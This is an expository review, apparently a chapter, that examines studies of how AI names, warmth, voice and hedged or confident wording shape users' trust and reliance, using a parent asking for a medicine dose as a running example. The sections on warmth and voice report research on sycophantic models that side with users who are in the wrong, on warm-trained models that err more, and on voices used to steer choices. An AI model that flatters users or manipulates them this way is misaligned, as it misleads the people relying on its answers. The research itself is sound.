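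Whether the parent infers competence or good will matters because only competence bears on whether the dose is right. A friend who cares about the child can still be wrong about paracetamol. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) distinguishes cognitive trust, which is confidence in an adviser's ability and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on the adviser's warmth and apparent concern.

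A name like Alex may not lead a parent to rely on an AI system, because its effect can fail at any step. She may not notice the name, or may reflect that a company picked it. She may think the name makes the system seem more human but no cleverer. Even if she likes the system and thinks it clever, she may still call the pharmacy.

Even if a name makes a chatbot seem more human, and this raises trust and then reliance, the effect shrinks at each step. In an invented example, a name makes a chatbot seem more human by 0.3 standard deviations, each standard deviation of humanlikeness adds 0.4 of trust, and each standard deviation of trust adds 0.4 of reliance. The name then raises reliance by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.05 standard deviations, and an experimenter would need some 6,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The assumed effect of trust on reliance is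 close to the correlation of 0.425 between stated and actual reliance in the previous section. If a name had a large effect on behaviour, it would probably be working in some other way as well.

### A car with the name Iris

The best-known evidence linking humanlike cues to trust comes from a driving simulator study, *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014). One group of participants drove a simulated car themselves, and another rode in a car that drove itself. For a third group, the self-driving car also had a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. General Motors funded the study through a grant. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, the company wanted to know whether people would be willing to trust a self-driving car.

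Participants saw Iris, the self-driving car with a name, as the most human of the three cars and reported trusting it most. They rated the nameless self-driving car somewhat lower on both counts and the ordinary car lowest. Participants then experienced a collision that the researchers had programmed to be unavoidable (MindBlog, 2014). The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust* reports that people riding with Iris had calmer heart rates and blamed the car and those connected with it less for the accident.

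The heart-rate result is valuable because people find it harder to control their pulse to please an experimenter than to change a questionnaire answer. But a passenger who stays calm may trust the car, or she may only be less alert because she has a voice for company, and either would be a problem if she was supposed to take the wheel. Nobody could have avoided this collision, so the experiment could not show whether Iris's passengers would have been slower to fix a mistake that they could have fixed. The drop in blame may mean that people are more lenient toward a humanlike car, or it may be reasonable, since a car in an unavoidable accident does not deserve much blame.

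The experiment gave the car a name, a gender and a voice all at once, so it cannot show which of them made the difference, or whether people would have responded to any of them alone. The voice may account for most of the effect, because a voice without a name or a face also makes a system seem more human. A talking car may also differ from a silent one in other ways, such as how bored its passengers are. Only the comparison between the two self-driving cars tests the three cues together, because Iris and the ordinary car also differed in who was driving.

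### What the pooled studies measure

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest that humanlike design raises trust. Haresamudram and colleagues summarise two of them. Eileen Roesler and colleagues (2021) combined 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, and found that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect (by convention, about half a standard deviation) on people's responses, including their trust in the robot. Markus Blut and colleagues (2021) pooled 108 samples, with about 11,000 people, covering service robots, chatbots and other AI, and also found a positive effect on trust.

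Both results concern trust as an attitude, not behaviour. If extra trust carries over into reliance in proportion to a correlation of 0.425, half a standard deviation more trust would increase reliance by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is a guess, and it is probably too high for chatbots, because a robot with arms and a face has many more human cues than a name above a text box.

Results of individual experiments can differ considerably from the average. Haresamudram and colleagues showed people videos of either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, each with one of four voices that varied in how human they sounded. Both the body and the voice changed how human the machine seemed, but neither had a significant effect on trust, whether measured with a questionnaire designed for trust in people or one designed for trust in technology.

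### The experiment in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran the largest experiment on names and manner, which the first section also discusses. They began with a preliminary study of what makes a chatbot seem human, in which 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68 per cent rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75 per cent rated it as conscious.

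When the researchers instead asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent of participants mentioned consciousness. They talked about the flow of the conversation (32.1 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4 per cent) and how fast it replied (22.5 per cent). The percentages are rough, because a language model sorted the answers and matched the human raters only moderately well, and the raters often disagreed with each other. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people credit a chatbot with consciousness mainly when a questionnaire offers them the option. The ratings may therefore overstate how much of a mind users see in a chatbot.

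In the main experiment, 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil talked to one of four versions of the chatbot, knowing that it was a language model. The four versions combined two designs with two levels of sociability. The humanlike design had a human emoji and name, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length, while the machinelike design had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral, uniform replies. The more sociable versions were warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable versions were factual and focused on the task.

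Humanlike design alone raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.204 on a five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.181. Together they raised ratings by 0.386 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522), about the sum of the separate effects. Judging by the spread of ratings in the preliminary study, the combined effect is about a third of a standard deviation. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence did not change significantly, which is one point where the link from humanlike design to trust can fail.

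The researchers measured trust by behaviour, using a trust game played for money. Each participant received 100 points, chose how many to send to the chatbot, and kept the rest. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot chose how many to return. Sending points paid off only if the chatbot returned more than a third of what it received. The amounts people sent to the most and least humanlike versions were almost identical (d = 0.002). The difference passed an equivalence test with limits of ±0.20 standard deviations, and the Bayes factors in favour of no effect ranged from 11.9 to 34.6 across the comparisons. Participants' stated trust did not rise significantly either.

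With about 600 people in each group, the figures imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.11 standard deviations either side of zero. This is strong evidence that a friendly name and manner don't make people in general hand over much more. It is weaker evidence against the chain of inferences, because on the invented figures above, a rise of a third of a standard deviation in humanlikeness would change behaviour by only about 0.05 standard deviations, well inside the interval.

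The trust game measured how far participants trusted the chatbot to be generous, even though the researchers had told them it wanted to maximise its own points. Whether its answers were correct played no part in the game, and the conversations were casual chat about everyday topics. The experiment therefore did not test whether people accept wrong answers more readily from a chatbot with a human name. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say that their results may not hold when people ask for medical or financial advice.

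Participants sent more messages to the most humanlike version of the chatbot than to the least humanlike one (d = 0.25), although the chatbot also wrote more, which may have encouraged them. Every conversation lasted between four and five minutes, so the result shows a livelier exchange but not whether people would spend more time with the chatbot at home.

The paper makes a good deal of differences between countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with humanlike design and no added warmth. The authors label these analyses exploratory, and there is reason to hold them loosely. Each country had about 100 people per version, enough to detect only effects of about 0.40 standard deviations. The country results cover six outcomes, three comparisons and six countries, or 108 estimates, of which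 five or so would look significant by chance. A significant result in Brazil and a non-significant one in Egypt also do not establish that Brazilians and Egyptians differ. (The team wrote an analysis plan beforehand, but through an upload problem it was never formally registered, and three of the four authors work for Google, which sells chatbots.)

### Named financial advisers

The 2026 evidence on names is most contradictory for financial advice. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky in which people in romantic relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a riskier fund and a safer one. An adviser then recommended switching to the other fund. In the first experiment, participants were much more willing to switch when the advice came from their partner than from an automated adviser.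 In the next, with 298 people, a third group got the advice from an automated adviser named Alex. This group was about as willing to switch as those advised by their partner, and more willing than those with a nameless automated adviser. Affective trust seemed to explain most of the difference.

The finding that the named software and a spouse did not differ is weak, because with about 100 people per group the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. The difference between the named and nameless advisers is better supported, but it still concerns what people said they would do with imaginary money. The scenario also had no right answer. The adviser always recommended whichever fund the participant had not chosen, so nobody could tell whether following the advice was a mistake.

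Reani and colleagues tested separately the cues that other researchers had combined. They independently varied an automated financial adviser's picture, name and style, which gave eight versions. The 1,256 participants, mostly Americans, had a guided conversation with the adviser, which then recommended an investment. They rated how human it seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Cue | Versions compared | Rise in humanlikeness | Effect size (d) | p |
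|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style of conversation | Friendly and human, or procedural and machinelike | 0.290 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Picture | Photograph of a person, or image of a computer | 0.204 | 0.13 | 0.050 |
| Name | "David", or "bot#156" | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.934 |

The name had no detectable effect on humanlikeness, and with over 600 people in each group, the data rule out an effect much larger than 0.1 standard deviations. None of the cues, alone or in combination, had a significant effect on cognitive or affective trust.

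The abstract nevertheless says that anthropomorphism reduces people's sense of risk by increasing trust. That claim rests on how human participants found the adviser, which the researchers measured rather than assigned. Participants who found it more human also trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. But someone who likes the adviser, or is in a generous mood, will tend to give high ratings on every question, and trusting an adviser may make it seem more human rather than the reverse. Overall, participants who found the adviser more human also saw slightly more risk in its recommendation. The reduction in perceived risk appears only in the part of the relationship that runs through cognitive trust, and a direct association in the other direction outweighs it, especially among people who said they knew a lot about finance.

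The null result on trust calls for the same caution. The most humanlike version scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on humanlikeness than the most machinelike one. If the whole correlation of 0.39 between humanlikeness and cognitive trust were causal, that difference would raise cognitive trust by about 0.14 standard deviations (0.35 × 0.39). With about 157 people in each of the eight groups, the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference that small between the two versions. The result is evidence against a strong effect of humanlike cues on trust, but it does not rule out a weak one.

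The two sets of results on names may not conflict as much as they seem to. Participants in the inheritance scenario knew almost nothing about the adviser except the name "Alex", whereas people who consulted "David" had a whole conversation to judge it by. "Bot#156" is also a label, and may be less off-putting than no label at all. If this explanation is right, a name matters most to people who have not used the system yet, and it may affect whether they try it more than whether they accept its answers. No experiment here tested that directly.

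### Good will, competence and age

A study by Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, fits with the idea that people read good will into a humanlike system more than skill. The researchers showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a Reddit post. They varied whether it offered one function or three and whether it explained its output, but not how human it was. Participants who found the assistant more intelligent also found it more human and trusted it more. When the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, participants who saw the assistant as more human still rated it more benevolent, but did not reliably rate it more able or more honest. Participants gave all these ratings in one sitting, so the direction of cause is uncertain here too.

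If humanlikeness mainly makes a system seem well-meaning, the reasoning of Waytz and colleagues needs amending. They held that people should trust a machine to do its job competently to the extent that it seems to have a humanlike mind. Passengers in a self-driving car may well want a driver who cares about them, but a parent asking a chatbot about a dose needs accurate pharmacological information, and apparent kindness is not evidence of accuracy.

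Older and younger people also differ in how human they find these systems. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, reanalysed data from 1,485 American adults. Each had read a simulated language model's answers to 20 questions on subjects from cooking to medication. The answers began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest. Hearing the answers in a synthetic voice affected how human the system seemed, but the word "I" did not.

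Participants aged 18 to 26 rated the system 1.14 points less human than average on a 25-point scale. They also found it less trustworthy and its answers less accurate. The cues had much the same effect at every age, so young people seem to start with less trust rather than being noticeably more resistant to the cues. Baby boomers, aged 58 to 77, found the system slightly more human than average but its answers less accurate. A group that sees a machine as more humanlike therefore does not necessarily believe it more. Because the data come from a single survey, they cannot separate the effect of being young from that of growing up with the internet.

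### Warmth and flattery

Unlike a name, a warmer manner can change the content of a model's answers, so researchers studying the effect of tone alone have to keep that content the same.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the effect of a friendly tone in an experiment with 804 people. Participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault, written either plainly or with the same content in the tone of a close friend. The friendly tone did not affect how right people thought they were, but it did affect moral trust, the belief that the system is honest and well-meaning. On the usual reading of the estimates, a friendly tone raised moral trust by 0.41 points on a scale from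 0 to 7 when the reply was critical, and slightly lowered it when the reply took the reader's side. Perhaps friendliness softens criticism but starts to look insincere when added to praise.

The content of the replies mattered more than their tone. In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Those with the approving chatbot became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, both morally and as a capable system, and were more inclined to use it again. This comparison probably overstates the effect of flattery, because the other chatbot was instructed to find fault and people may have rated it lower for that.

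The approving chatbot supported everyone, so its flattery had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence that a user was right. Ordinary models are less extreme. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them on 2,000 posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models cleared the writer in 51 per cent of cases. Suppose that the same models clear 90 per cent of people who are in the right. The ratio is then 0.90 ÷ 0.51, or about 1.8, which would raise a user's chance of being right from 50 per cent to about 64 per cent, probably far less than she thinks.

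A model may also become less accurate when developers train it to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) further trained five models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on real conversations whose replies they had rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions, given in their preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to express empathy, reassure the user and validate the user's feelings without changing any factual detail.

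The warm models nonetheless made more mistakes than the originals on four sets of questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 on general trivia, with an average rise of 7.43 across the four sets. (The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average for plain questions.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said she was sad, and to 11 points when she stated a false belief along with her question.

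Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. Except for the smallest, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Their answers were shorter, but after adjusting for length their error rate was still 6.99 points higher. The strongest evidence came when the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The researchers acknowledge that the cold style may differ from the warm one in more than warmth. Warmth is still the likely cause, perhaps because in human writing a kind tone often goes with a reluctance to contradict. The models date from 2024, and developers may since have learned to train a kind tone without that reluctance.

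If the finding holds more widely, a warm manner is a mild reason for someone choosing between chatbots to trust one less. Suppose that half of all chatbots are plain and wrong 20 per cent of the time, and that half are warm and wrong 27.4 per cent of the time. Of every 1,000 answers from each kind, 800 plain ones and 726 warm ones are right. Warm chatbots then give 47.6 per cent of the right answers and 57.8 per cent of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.82. A frightened parent who guesses the wrong dose when asking a chatbot would probably welcome a kind reply most, but the ratio is further below 1 for her, because worry and a mistaken guess are the sort of conditions under which the warm models did worst.

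## Humanlike voice

Many AI systems now speak their answers as well as displaying them, and a voice conveys more than the words. To test whether this affects trust, researchers have compared speech with text, natural-sounding voices with mechanical ones, and confident delivery with hesitant delivery. The results differ enough that a finding from one comparison is weak evidence about the others.

### What a voice adds to the words

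People form an impression of a speaker before they weigh what the speaker says. *Robot Voices in Daily Life* (Schreibelmayr and Mara, 2022) reviews research in which listeners inferred a person's gender, age, mood and social group from the voice alone. It also cites studies of similar responses to machines, in which people treated two voices from one computer as two separate individuals, and people who heard a questionnaire read aloud gave the kind of flattering answers they give a human interviewer.

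Listeners also judge how sure a speaker is from pitch, pace, stress and pauses. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ambika Kirkland and colleagues (2022) found that filled pauses such as "um", speech rate and pitch all affect how confident someone sounds. Saying "five millilitres" with a rising tone instead of a falling one makes it sound like a question.

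How smoothly a person speaks can be evidence of whether their answer is right. Suppose a pharmacist answers 80 per cent of dosing questions correctly, and hesitates over 10 per cent of her right answers and 40 per cent of her wrong ones. A parent who hears her hesitate should lower the estimated chance that the answer is right from 80 to 50 per cent, and a parent who hears a smooth answer should raise it to about 86. An ordinary speech synthesiser reads out right and wrong doses equally smoothly, so its smoothness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate. A parent who interprets it as they would the pharmacist's smoothness becomes six points more confident without justification.

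*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research on deception in which listeners found certain features of speech trustworthy, although those features did not reliably indicate whether the person speaking was telling the truth.

### Speech and text

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of speech with text, and the age study in the previous section reanalysed its data. Some of the 2,165 participants in the 2024 study only read the simulated model's answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and how risky it would be to rely on it if it was wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere.

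Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, see less risk in relying on it, or say they were less likely to check the answers. The voice had less effect for answers about medication and careers than for answers about health, so it may have the least effect on a parent asking about a dose.

The effect on accuracy ratings was small. In the later analysis by age, Cohn and colleagues estimate an odds ratio of 1.12 for the voice. If the conditions were coded in the usual way, this ratio compares the voice with the average of the two conditions, and the odds of a higher rating were about 25 per cent greater with the voice than without it. If half of the people who only read an answer rated it at least "mostly accurate", about 55 per cent of those who also heard it would do so. The later analysis reuses the original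 data, so it is not a replication.

Neither analysis shows whether the voice led people to accept wrong answers. The researchers varied the voice and the pronoun but not whether the answers were correct, and participants only rated answers to questions that someone else had chosen. The experiment therefore could not measure d′ or the criterion.

Other comparisons suggest that speech affects impressions more reliably than it affects judgements of competence. Zhang and colleagues mention a study in which praise from a computer agent made the agent seem nicer when spoken, but more intelligent when given only as text. The talking car Iris gained more trust than a silent one, though it also had a name and a gender. Haresamudram and colleagues describe an experiment in which failure lowered people's trust in a silent robot, but people trusted a talking robot that failed about as much as a faultless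 one. If that result holds for chatbots, speech might affect trust most after a mistake.

### Natural and mechanical voices

People generally prefer voices that sound more human. Schreibelmayr and Mara played each of 165 people one of five female voices and told them that it belonged to a robot. The most realistic voice got the highest ratings for pleasantness and the lowest for eeriness, although the "uncanny valley" hypothesis holds that things which seem almost human are eerie. Participants were also more likely to give a realistic voice a human name, such as "Julia" rather than "T380". The experiment measured how much people liked the voices and where they would accept them, but not whether they would believe what the voices said.

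Haresamudram and colleagues, whose null result on trust appears in the previous section, showed people an assistant called Otto successfully planning a holiday. Otto spoke with a recorded human voice, an AI-generated voice, the basic voice built into an Apple computer, or a human recording distorted to sound robotic. The researchers left the distorted voice out of their main analysis because 32 people complained that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant.

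Differences in trust between the other three voices were far from significant on the questionnaire designed for trust in people (p = 0.30). They fell just short of significance on the questionnaire designed for trust in technology (p = 0.051), where the voices accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings. There may be a small effect. Median trust was 5 or 6 out of 7 with every voice, presumably because Otto had done the job well, which left little room for a better voice to raise it.

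The symptom-checker study by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues goes further because participants had to act on what they heard. Each of 81 people read eight short descriptions of patients' symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence. They then heard an AI recommendation, which agreed with their choice in half the cases and contradicted it in the rest, and chose again. An expressive synthetic voice with audible breaths gave the recommendation in four cases, and a flat, low-pitched one gave it in the other four. The researchers wrote the recommendations in advance, and the content did not depend on the voice.

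Over 648 trials, participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 per cent of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 per cent when it agreed. The contrast is less striking than it looks, since someone who has just heard agreement has no reason to switch. Agreement raised confidence by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09.

Participants rated the expressive voice as more human, warm, pleasant and trustworthy than the flat one, but not as more competent. The voice made no detectable difference to how agreement and contradiction affected their confidence, or to how often they switched answers when contradicted. The evidence on confidence is fairly good, because the 95 per cent interval rules out a difference between the voices of more than about a third of a point in the gap between the effects of agreement and contradiction. The evidence on switching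 is much weaker. The study's coefficients imply that participants gave way to a contradiction about 45 per cent of the time with the expressive voice and 42 per cent with the flat one. With only 162 such trials per voice, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 11 points either way, so the expressive voice could have persuaded quite a few more participants or slightly fewer.

The researchers gave the expressive voice hesitations such as "ähm" to make it sound natural, but hesitations also make a speaker sound unsure. If sounding human made the advice more persuasive and sounding unsure made it less so, the two effects could have cancelled out.

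The study is also limited in what it can show about wrong answers. The researchers, who are not doctors, wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset and scored no option as correct. Nobody can therefore tell whether the participants who switched were relying too much on the AI or sensibly taking advice, and d′ can't be calculated. Sixteen participants came from a live event and the rest from the researchers' extended personal networks. About 85 per cent of them were under 35.

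### Confident and hesitant delivery

Carter and colleagues varied how an automated aid called SAM spoke and recorded whether it was right. After exclusions, 93 students viewed 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope and had to name each ship's type and heading. SAM gave its recommendation aloud, and the students could accept it or enter their own answer. They learned immediately whether they were right.

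SAM was right half the time. It made no errors in clear weather, was right about half the ships in haze, and always got at least one detail wrong in fog. Its voice, a processed recording of a man, came in three versions. The first was monotone. The second used a falling tone for one part of the answer and a rising tone for the other, assigned at random. The third used a falling tone for everything SAM had right and a rising tone for the part it had wrong.

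| SAM's voice | Rated humanlikeness | Trust questionnaire | Confidence in accepted advice (1–7) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.93 | 4.55 | 4.99 | 2.06 |
| Random inflection | 1.65 | 4.90 | 4.97 | 2.16 |
| Informative inflection | 2.02 | 5.39 | 5.79 | 4.54 |

Random inflection made SAM sound more human but did not help students judge when to accept its advice. With a d′ of 2.06, a student with no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice would accept about 85 per cent of right answers and 15 per cent of wrong ones. The rates would be almost the same with a d′ of 2.16. With a d′ of 4.54, the student would accept about 99 per cent of right answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones.

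The other two groups scored high even though SAM's voice gave them no useful information. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that SAM does well in clear conditions, struggles in haze and "super-struggles" in fog. A student who accepted everything in clear weather, rejected everything in fog and chose at random in haze would have a d′ of about 1.9. The students in those groups may therefore have relied mainly on the weather. It was a much better guide than SAM's manner, so they had little reason to listen for doubt in its voice. A parent reading a dose on a screen usually has no comparable cue.

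The informative voice was a better signal than any real system could give, because its tone rose with every wrong answer and never with a right one. The researchers also told students in that group that SAM expressed certainty and uncertainty through its voice, and had them practise until they could tell the two tones apart. The group therefore differed from the random-inflection group in having a useful signal, an explanation of it, and practice in hearing it. The experiment doesn't show whether untrained users would notice the rising tone and take it for doubt. The training does not affect the comparison between monotone and random inflection, because neither of those groups had it.

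Trust questionnaire scores barely differed between the informative voice and the random one. The Bayes factor in favour of a difference was 1.24, which is almost no evidence, although d′ was more than twice as high with the informative voice. It is also unclear from the questionnaire whether random inflection raised trust over a monotone voice. A researcher who had measured only trust could have concluded that students appreciated a more human voice, and would have missed that one version signalled when SAM was wrong. Carter and colleagues analysed d′ but not the criterion, so the study does not show directly whether random inflection made students readier to accept advice. Students were as confident in the advice they accepted with random inflection as with the monotone voice.

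They also varied SAM's appearance, showing either a humanoid robot or a camera lens, and found no effect on trust, confidence or d′. But participants rated the robot no more human than the lens (1.46 against 1.56), so the null result is weak evidence about the effect of humanlike faces. The abstract's claim that people saw the robot as more human comes from a follow-up in which 17 people rated both pictures side by side.

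Zhang and colleagues found that delivery had much larger effects on choices. They played 36 people synthetic female voices in Mandarin, in styles that included authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and hesitant, and tested whether these could steer listeners towards a particular product or a false answer. With an authoritative voice, the share who chose the target rose from 22.7 to 77.3 per cent in question-answering, and from 2.9 to 61.7 per cent in shopping. The paper's headline figure, a 2,027.6 per cent increase, is the shopping result, and is so high largely because the starting share was tiny. Exaggerating a style could backfire, particularly with urgency. The sample is too small to show how big such effects would be among ordinary users, but rises of more than 50 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance.

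### Why voice changes choices in some experiments

Mateusz Dubiel and colleagues (2024) also found that voice can change choices. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, the quality of a synthetic voice influenced what people chose even though the options stayed the same. Dubiel's team suggested that voice could serve as a "dark pattern", a design that steers users against their own interests.

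These results conflict less with the null findings than they seem to, because the tasks differ in how much information people have besides the voice. The symptom checker named a diagnosis and explained how the symptoms fitted it, and participants had already formed their own view. Carter's students could see the ship and the weather. When a listener finds products about equally attractive, a slight liking for one voice could decide the choice.

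A voice can also single out one option from others. A chatbot usually reads every answer in the same voice, but if a shopping assistant reads one product in a firm voice and the rest flatly, the listener may take the difference as a recommendation. As with defaults, the value of that recommendation depends on what the person who chose the emphasis knew and wanted.

The effect of a voice may also depend on how the system behaves. Cohn and colleagues cite an investment game in which participants gave more money to a system with a standard southern English accent than to ones with regional accents, but only when the system paid them back generously. By contrast, Haresamudram and colleagues mention a study in which a "smiling" voice kept trust high despite evidence that the speaker did not deserve it.

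### What developers have said

In its 2024 system card (a risk report) for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, OpenAI warned that a humanlike voice could worsen users' misplaced trust in false answers. Comparisons of speech with text give this some support, since people rate spoken answers as slightly more accurate. It is reasonable to worry that people also act on more wrong answers when they hear them, but no study has tested this directly.

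Cohn and colleagues quote Apple's guidance for Siri, which includes the instruction "Avoid using personal pronouns". In their experiment, the word "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. Apple's rule may therefore do some good in health, but it leaves the stronger cue, the voice, in place. The researchers, most of whom worked for Google, said they wanted to inform principles for designing such systems, which is not the same as setting company policy.

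Some ethicists want medical AI to sound plainly artificial. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, Stephen Milford and colleagues (2025) argue that a humanlike manner invites patients to mistake a program for a doctor. The symptom-checker study suggests that a mechanical voice would do little to stop people from deferring to bad advice, though it did not test whether they would know they were talking to a program.

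Carter and colleagues recommend that designers decide what useful information a humanlike feature will convey before they add it. A developer could have a chatbot's voice rise or falter when the model is unsure, but this would be informative only if the model were unsure more often when it was wrong. If the voice faltered over 10 per cent of right doses and 40 per cent of wrong ones, as the invented pharmacist does, its hesitation would be as informative as hers. The developer would also have to stop adding "um" to make the voice sound natural, because decorative hesitations make the real ones harder to interpret.

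## Confident, fluent and long answers

The wording of a written answer can make it sound sure or unsure. "I'm certain it's 5 ml" and "I think it's 5 ml" recommend the same dose with different degrees of confidence. Linguists call wording that weakens a claim a hedge, and wording that strengthens it a booster. An answer may also seem more credible because it is long or easy to read. Unlike a system's name or face, wording can change from one answer to the next, so it may give some evidence of whether a particular answer is accurate.

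### Why confidence and easy prose persuade

People tend to take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to choose between two imaginary financial advisers, and most tended to prefer the more confident one, although her forecasts were overconfident. The heuristic makes some sense because speakers who make confident mistakes usually lose credibility. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which confident speakers persuaded people at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in speakers who had hedged was more resilient. A pharmacist who will see the same parents next week therefore has a reason to hedge when she is unsure, but a parent who gets the wrong dose from a confident chatbot and never learns the correct one won't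 know to trust it less.

Ease of reading has a similar effect. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, although the colour had no bearing on their accuracy. Perhaps sentences that are easy to read feel familiar, and familiar claims are more often true. Clear prose can also be real evidence of accuracy, since people who don't understand a subject often write about it badly. But language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so their fluency is almost no evidence that they are right. The main experiments on AI answers have varied confidence and length rather than ease of reading, so fluency is a plausible but largely untested explanation for some of their results.

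### Hedged medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. The engine never hedged with one of these groups. With the other two, it began half its answers with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

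People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the engine's answers, agreed with them less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. That doesn't establish that the two kinds differ, but there is a plausible reason why they might. "I'm not sure" is about the system, whereas "there is uncertainty" may suggest that doctors themselves disagree, in which case looking elsewhere would not help. (Among people, the marketing researchers Oba and Berger found that first-person hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than impersonal ones.)

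The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was as likely on a right answer as on a wrong one (a likelihood ratio of 1). People's accuracy still rose. The hedges may have prompted people to check more, which would raise d′. But people could also have done better just by becoming more cautious. Suppose, with invented figures, that without hedges they accept 93 per cent of right answers and 69 per cent of wrong ones, and that with hedges they accept 84 per cent and 50 per cent. Their d′ is 1 in both cases, but when the engine is right half the time, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions rises from 62 to 67 per cent.

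If the engine were right 90 per cent of the time, the same change would lower their accuracy from 87 to 81 per cent. On these figures, random hedges help only if the engine is right less than about 68 per cent of the time. Microsoft's design guidance cites this experiment and suggests first-person hedges to reduce overreliance, but advises developers to test them with actual users because such measures can backfire. They could, for example, make people doubt a system that is usually right.

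### Boosters, hedges and plain statements

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 Americans 106 questions about obscure capital cities, each with the opening words of a reply from an AI agent named Marvin, such as "I think it's...", but no answer. Participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90 per cent of the time when the reply opened with an expression of certainty, and only about 10 per cent of the time when it opened with a hedge. Plain openings such as "The answer is" also got nearly 90 per cent, so people seem to treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

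The difference of about 80 percentage points is probably near the most that wording can produce, because participants had only the wording to judge by. The test can't show whether people accept wrong answers, since it contained no answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore had three more groups of 25 people play 50 rounds with complete answers, half of them wrong, and feedback after each round. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up.

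In the first group, Marvin used boosters only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, and participants made the right choice 97 per cent of the time. In the second, Marvin also used boosters on five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on 73 per cent of the wrong boosted answers and 81 per cent of all boosted answers, which implies that they relied on about 85 per cent of the right ones. Their d′ for telling right boosted answers from wrong ones was therefore only about 0.4.

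Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but Guo and colleagues' objection to such measures applies here. About two-thirds of the boosted answers in those rounds were right, so relying on all of them would have earned an average of a third of a point per answer, while looking them up earned nothing.

The misplaced boosters also worsened later choices. In the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording again matched its accuracy, this group chose correctly 86 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for a third group, for whom Marvin had instead hedged on five right answers. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which probably raised all of these figures.

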